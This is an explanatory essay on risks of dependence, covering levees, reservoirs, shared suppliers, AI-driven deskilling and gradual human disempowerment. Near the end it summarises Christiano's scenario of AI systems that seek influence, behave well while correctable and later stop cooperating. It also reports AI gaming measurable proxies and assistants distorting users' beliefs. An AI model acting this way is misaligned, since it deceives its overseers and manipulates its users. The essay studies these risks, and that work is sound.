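Suppose that 100 hospitals are each deciding whether to switch to the same prescribing system. Switching saves a hospital £1 million a year, but it leaves one fewer hospital able to take in patients when the system fails, which adds £20,000 to the expected yearly losses of each of the 100 hospitals. Each hospital therefore gains £980,000 a year from its own switch. Once all of them have switched, each saves £1 million but bears £2 million in expected losses, so they are all worse off than before.

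The self-torturer needs to keep a resolution, but a resolution by one hospital would achieve very little. The hospitals need an agreement, or a regulator who can make some of them use a different system.

### The levee effect

The American geographer Gilbert White saw a similar problem on rivers. In a 1945 study of how people adjust to floods, he wrote that floods are "acts of God" but flood losses are largely acts of man. When a town builds a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land, floods become rarer, so people feel safe and build more houses near the water. A flood that gets past the levee then destroys far more than the old floods did. Researchers call this the levee effect.

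Building more homes behind a levee can raise expected losses by more than the levee reduces them. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5%, and the number of homes behind it then rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If a flood destroys every home, the expected loss rises from 20 homes a year (2% of 1,000) to 50 (0.5% of 10,000), and the worst single loss grows tenfold. The expected loss is higher than before the levee once there are more than 4,000 homes.

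Residents would see no sign that they had reached that number. The levee lowers the chance of at least one flood in 30 years from about 45% to 14%, so most people who live there that long will never see a flood and will conclude that the levee works. Each family is also right that the levee makes its own home safer.

The calculation leaves out where the other 9,000 families would have lived without the levee. If they had lived on higher ground with a yearly flood risk of 0.1%, the total loss would have been 29 homes a year, still well below 50. If they had settled beside another river with a risk of 1%, the total would have been 110, and the levee would have reduced the damage. A fair comparison also has to count what people gain from living near the river.

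Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled an imaginary settlement, WetTown, over 2,000 years. The town grows faster when it is near the river. A flood makes people afraid, so they move away, raise the levees if they can afford to, or do both. Their fear then halves about every 15 years, and the town drifts back towards the water. Raising the levees also halves the shock of the latest flood, because people feel that somebody has dealt with it.

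With the values that the researchers chose, the share of the town that a flood destroys is:

F = 1 − exp(−(W + 0.5H) / 0.01D)

W is how high the river would rise without levees, H is the height of the levees and D is the town's distance from the river, all in metres. The term 0.5H accounts for levees confining the river and pushing its water higher. If W + 0.5H is no more than H, the levees hold and there is no damage.

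In a flood with W = 6, a town 2,000 metres from the river loses about 26% of its wealth if it has no levee. With a 10-metre levee, the water rises to 11 metres and spills over. The town then loses 42% if it has stayed where it was, and about 67% if it has moved to 1,000 metres from the river. The higher water and the move both add to the damage.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the model with three prices for levees. When levees were cheap, the town built them after its first flood and then had few floods, some of them catastrophic. When they were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the town but did less damage. At the middle price, the town could not afford levees until about year 700, and after that it moved closer to the river and its floods became rarer and worse.

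In the model, whether relying on cheap levees made the town poorer depended on how well the levees lasted. The town that could build them cheaply grew the least when levees lost half their height in 200 years, but grew the most, despite its rare disasters, when they lost only about 5%.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues built the main causes of the levee effect into their model's equations, so the model cannot prove that the effect is real. They call the model an educated hypothesis that cannot predict what will happen in a particular place. They cite Occhiobello, on the Po in northern Italy, as a real example that fits the model. Its population grew as people raised the levees. In 1951 a levee failed and the flood drove many people away. The survivors built higher levees, and the population began to grow again.

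One town is weak evidence, since its population could have grown for other reasons. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues studied thousands of US levee systems from a national database. They used about 70 years of land records to compare the growth of built-up land behind each levee with growth in the surrounding county, before and after the levee was built. On average, growth sped up more behind the levees than in the counties as a whole.

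The comparison makes it less likely that general prosperity explains the result, but officials may still have built levees where they already expected a town to expand. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* also shows counties where growth slowed after construction, and the team acknowledges that it measured buildings, not flood risk. The effect seems to have weakened over time, which the team attributes to American laws on building in floodplains. If that is right, governments can use such laws to reduce dependence on levees while keeping their protection.

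A levee can make some homes riskier even if nobody new moves in. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, researchers who modelled the Sny levee on the Mississippi found that it prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms. But for up to a third of the homes behind it, the expected damage was higher with the levee than without it, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levee also raises floods by up to eight feet in the town of Hannibal, whose residents don't benefit from it.

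### The reservoir effect

Di Baldassarre and other colleagues applied the same idea to drought in *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects* (2018). They describe two ways a reservoir can worsen water shortages. In a supply–demand cycle, the new water lets a city or its farms grow until they need all of it. In the reservoir effect, people rely on the reservoir so heavily that a drought does more damage than it would have before.

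For example, a city might use 100 units of water a year from a river that supplies 200 in a normal year and 80 in a drought. Without a reservoir, the city is short of a fifth of its water in a drought. A reservoir that holds 120 units would cover that shortage for six years. But if the city grows until it uses 160 units a year, the same reservoir lasts only 18 months, and after that the city is short of half its water. By then, residents may also have filled in their wells, and farmers may have replaced crops that survive a dry year with orchards that would die in one.

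In 2016 Linda Kuil and colleagues found this pattern in a model of the ancient Maya. Reservoirs carried the population through short droughts, but when the reservoirs ran dry, the shortage harmed more people.

People can see a reservoir emptying but not a levee weakening. During the drought of 2015 to 2018, Cape Town officials published dam levels and the date they expected to turn off the taps. Residents cut their water use by about half, and the taps stayed on. The city depended almost entirely on its reservoirs, but it responded in time because the danger was visible and everyone could do something about it.

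### Lost skills and shared suppliers

When people depend on software, the alternative they lose is often their own skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can now point them out on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors' unassisted work after the doctors began using such a program.

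The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the program arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the program, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, since the centres' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. When they used the program, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original rate. Perhaps their skill had declined so much that the program could not make up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload would produce the same result. Three months is also a short time for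 doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill.

A randomised experiment has tested a related question, whether people learn less when AI helps them. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which 52 programmers had to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test without AI afterwards, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Because assignment was random, workload cannot explain the gap, but the experiment was small and covered a single short task. If the result holds for longer training, a profession could lose a skill without any of its members forgetting it, because their replacements never learned it.

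Alternatives also disappear when many organisations choose the same supplier. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures against such failures, estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

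Microsoft calculated that fewer than 1% of Windows machines had crashed, but the damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many of the organisations that other people rely on. Some coped far better than others. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while American Airlines was running almost normally after one day.

Sharing a supplier can make the worst day much worse without changing the average loss. If ten hospitals use ten different suppliers, each of which fails independently on one day in 1,000, the hospitals together lose an average of ten working days in every 1,000. If they all use the same supplier, the average is still ten, but all ten hospitals lose the same day, and none can help another. A manager who looks only at how often each hospital's computers fail will see no difference.

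### Institutions that need people less

In all these cases people depend on a system that may fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that arises even if the systems work perfectly, because people would come to depend on institutions that no longer need people to function.

Kulveit and colleagues start with the question of why governments and economies serve people at all. People control these institutions partly by explicit means, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. But institutions also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they think this need may matter more. Governments have paid for schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable recruits. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot.

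If AI systems could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, that need would shrink. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect that without those wages, companies would produce more for whoever has the money, including other automated companies.

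A government's dependence on its citizens would shrink in the same way. If 80% of its revenue comes from taxes on wages, a general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40% of its income, and it will probably negotiate. If AI companies pay nearly all the tax and taxes on wages supply only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%, so it has much less reason to negotiate even though citizens still have the right to strike.

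Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, this argument does not require a trigger, because everyone involved can have an ordinary reason for what they do. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts may fall behind its rivals. The AI systems do not have to seek power or disobey anyone.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem may make another worse. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living when it no longer needed their taxes.

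Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while they lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages could be a misleading guide to which is coming. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete.

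### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The closest parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show that a government grows more independent of its citizens when it does not need their money. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil has held back democracy since about 1980, after many governments took over their oil from foreign companies.

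Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world despite its oil wealth. This suggests that good institutions can survive a loss of citizens' economic leverage, at least for some decades. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. In both cases, however, the state still needs human officials and soldiers, and most pensioners have children who work. These cases show that people can safely lose some of their leverage, but they don't show what happens when people lose nearly all of it.

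Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wants. People could then ask their AI advisers whether they were losing control, and follow the advice. He was more worried that a small group of people would use AI to seize power.

His objection is strong for anyone who can act alone, like the self-torturer, but weaker for the 100 hospitals. An honest adviser would tell each hospital that switching saves it £980,000, but if they all switched, they would all end up worse off. Good advisers might also help the hospitals negotiate an agreement, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI "delegates" that could represent people's interests. The main point in dispute is whether such agreements would hold between rival countries, and nobody has good evidence about it.

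Another objection is that people who own shares and land would stay in charge even if nobody had a job. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. But many of those landowners remained rich, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Most people also own too little to live on, so they would benefit little even if owners did stay in charge.

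Some early data concern individual users rather than institutions. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including two who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for this, though the rate rose over time. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others.

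The study measured the potential for harm in what people typed, not what happened to them afterwards, and it did not directly examine governments or markets. But the ratings give some reason to doubt that users will correct the problem by themselves. A company that trains its assistant to get high ratings could be rewarding the conversations that weaken people's judgement, much as the self-torturer is paid $10,000 for each turn of the dial.

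### Christiano's two endings

The first part of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a similar future, which he called a "slow-rolling catastrophe". It concerns goals that are hard to measure. It is easier to train an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, because reports can be counted. A police force might achieve excellent figures while victims find it harder and harder to report anything. If this happened in companies and governments everywhere, people would see good numbers and gradually lose the ability to understand or change what was happening.

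In the second part, training accidentally produces systems that try to gain influence. They behave well while people can still correct them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster puts some of them in unfamiliar conditions, and they fail or stop cooperating. Their failure disrupts the others, which also fail, and people cannot manage without these systems.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that Christiano was describing a familiar problem, in which an agent such as a lawyer or manager knows more than the person who hired them. Economists have studied it for decades, and Hanson saw no sign in their work that cleverer agents do drastically more harm. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and found that it could not settle the question. Its models usually give the agent extra information but assume that the employer understands the situation well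 enough to write a sensible contract, whereas the people in Christiano's first scenario no longer do.

His two endings require different kinds of evidence. People could avert the second by keeping a working alternative for when the systems failed. That would not prevent the first, in which nothing breaks and nobody has an obvious reason to use the alternative.

### Measuring dependence as an event, a process or both

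Dependence can end in a sudden failure or in a gradual loss of control. Treating each outcome as an event, as a process or as both gives quite different results:

| Outcome | Framing | What it measures | When it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failure | Event | Yearly chance and size of a failure | When someone updates the size, or after a failure | Growth in what rests on the system |
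| Sudden failure | Process | Use, remaining skills, cost of leaving | Often years ahead | How likely a failure is |
| Sudden failure | Both | Expected and worst loss as dependence grows | When the loss passes a set limit or a drill fails | Faults nobody thought to test |
| Gradual loss of control | Event | Date of a takeover or a point of no return | Late or never | A loss with no decisive date |
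| Gradual loss of control | Process | People's share of income, taxes and decisions | Early but ambiguously | Whether people could still take control back |
| Gradual loss of control | Both | The same trends, with dated tests of taking control back | When a test fails | People who no longer want control |

Treating a sudden failure as a single event works if forecasters keep their estimates up to date. An official who only counts floods will report that the levee has cut them by three-quarters. If the official recalculated the expected loss every year, they would see it pass its old level at 4,000 homes without waiting for a flood.

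A count of homes behind the levee is a process measure, and it would show the trend from the first new street. By itself it would also raise many false alarms, since a growing town behind a sound levee may be better off. Multiplying the count by the chance that the levee will fail makes it useful.

Drills show how well an organisation can work without a system it depends on. A hospital that turns off its prescribing system for one planned hour a month learns how many patients its staff can treat on paper, and its nurses get some practice. But drills cost money and cover only failures that somebody has imagined. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021), in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, point out that even the people who design and run modern systems cannot always understand their weaknesses, so small faults may grow unseen. Before the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, an airline could have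 rehearsed the loss of one data centre many times without ever rehearsing the loss of thousands of separate computers at once.

The event framing works much worse for a gradual loss of control. An observer waiting for a coup or a rogue AI may never see either, because elections continue and every system does what its owner asks while control is being lost. There may be a point of no return, but nobody would notice when it was reached.

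Kulveit and colleagues propose process measures, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Changes in these measures could give an early warning, but they would be hard to interpret. A falling share for workers could mean that people are losing power, or that they have chosen to work less and live on their investments. The researchers say they have not yet found the thresholds at which human influence is seriously at risk.

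Combining the two framings would mean adding distinct events to a gradual process. A city that lets an AI system allocate its housing could require a vote every three years on whether to keep the system, and have human officials make the decisions for a month before each vote. If the officials could no longer do the job, the city would have dated, public evidence that it had lost that ability. This plan resembles Quinn's advice to choose a stopping point before the steps begin.

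Such a test would show whether people could take back control, but not whether they would want to. After 20 years of good service, residents might vote to cancel the next test as a waste of money. A housing department can run such a test, but no country could hand its whole economy back to human managers for a month, and a government that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to try.
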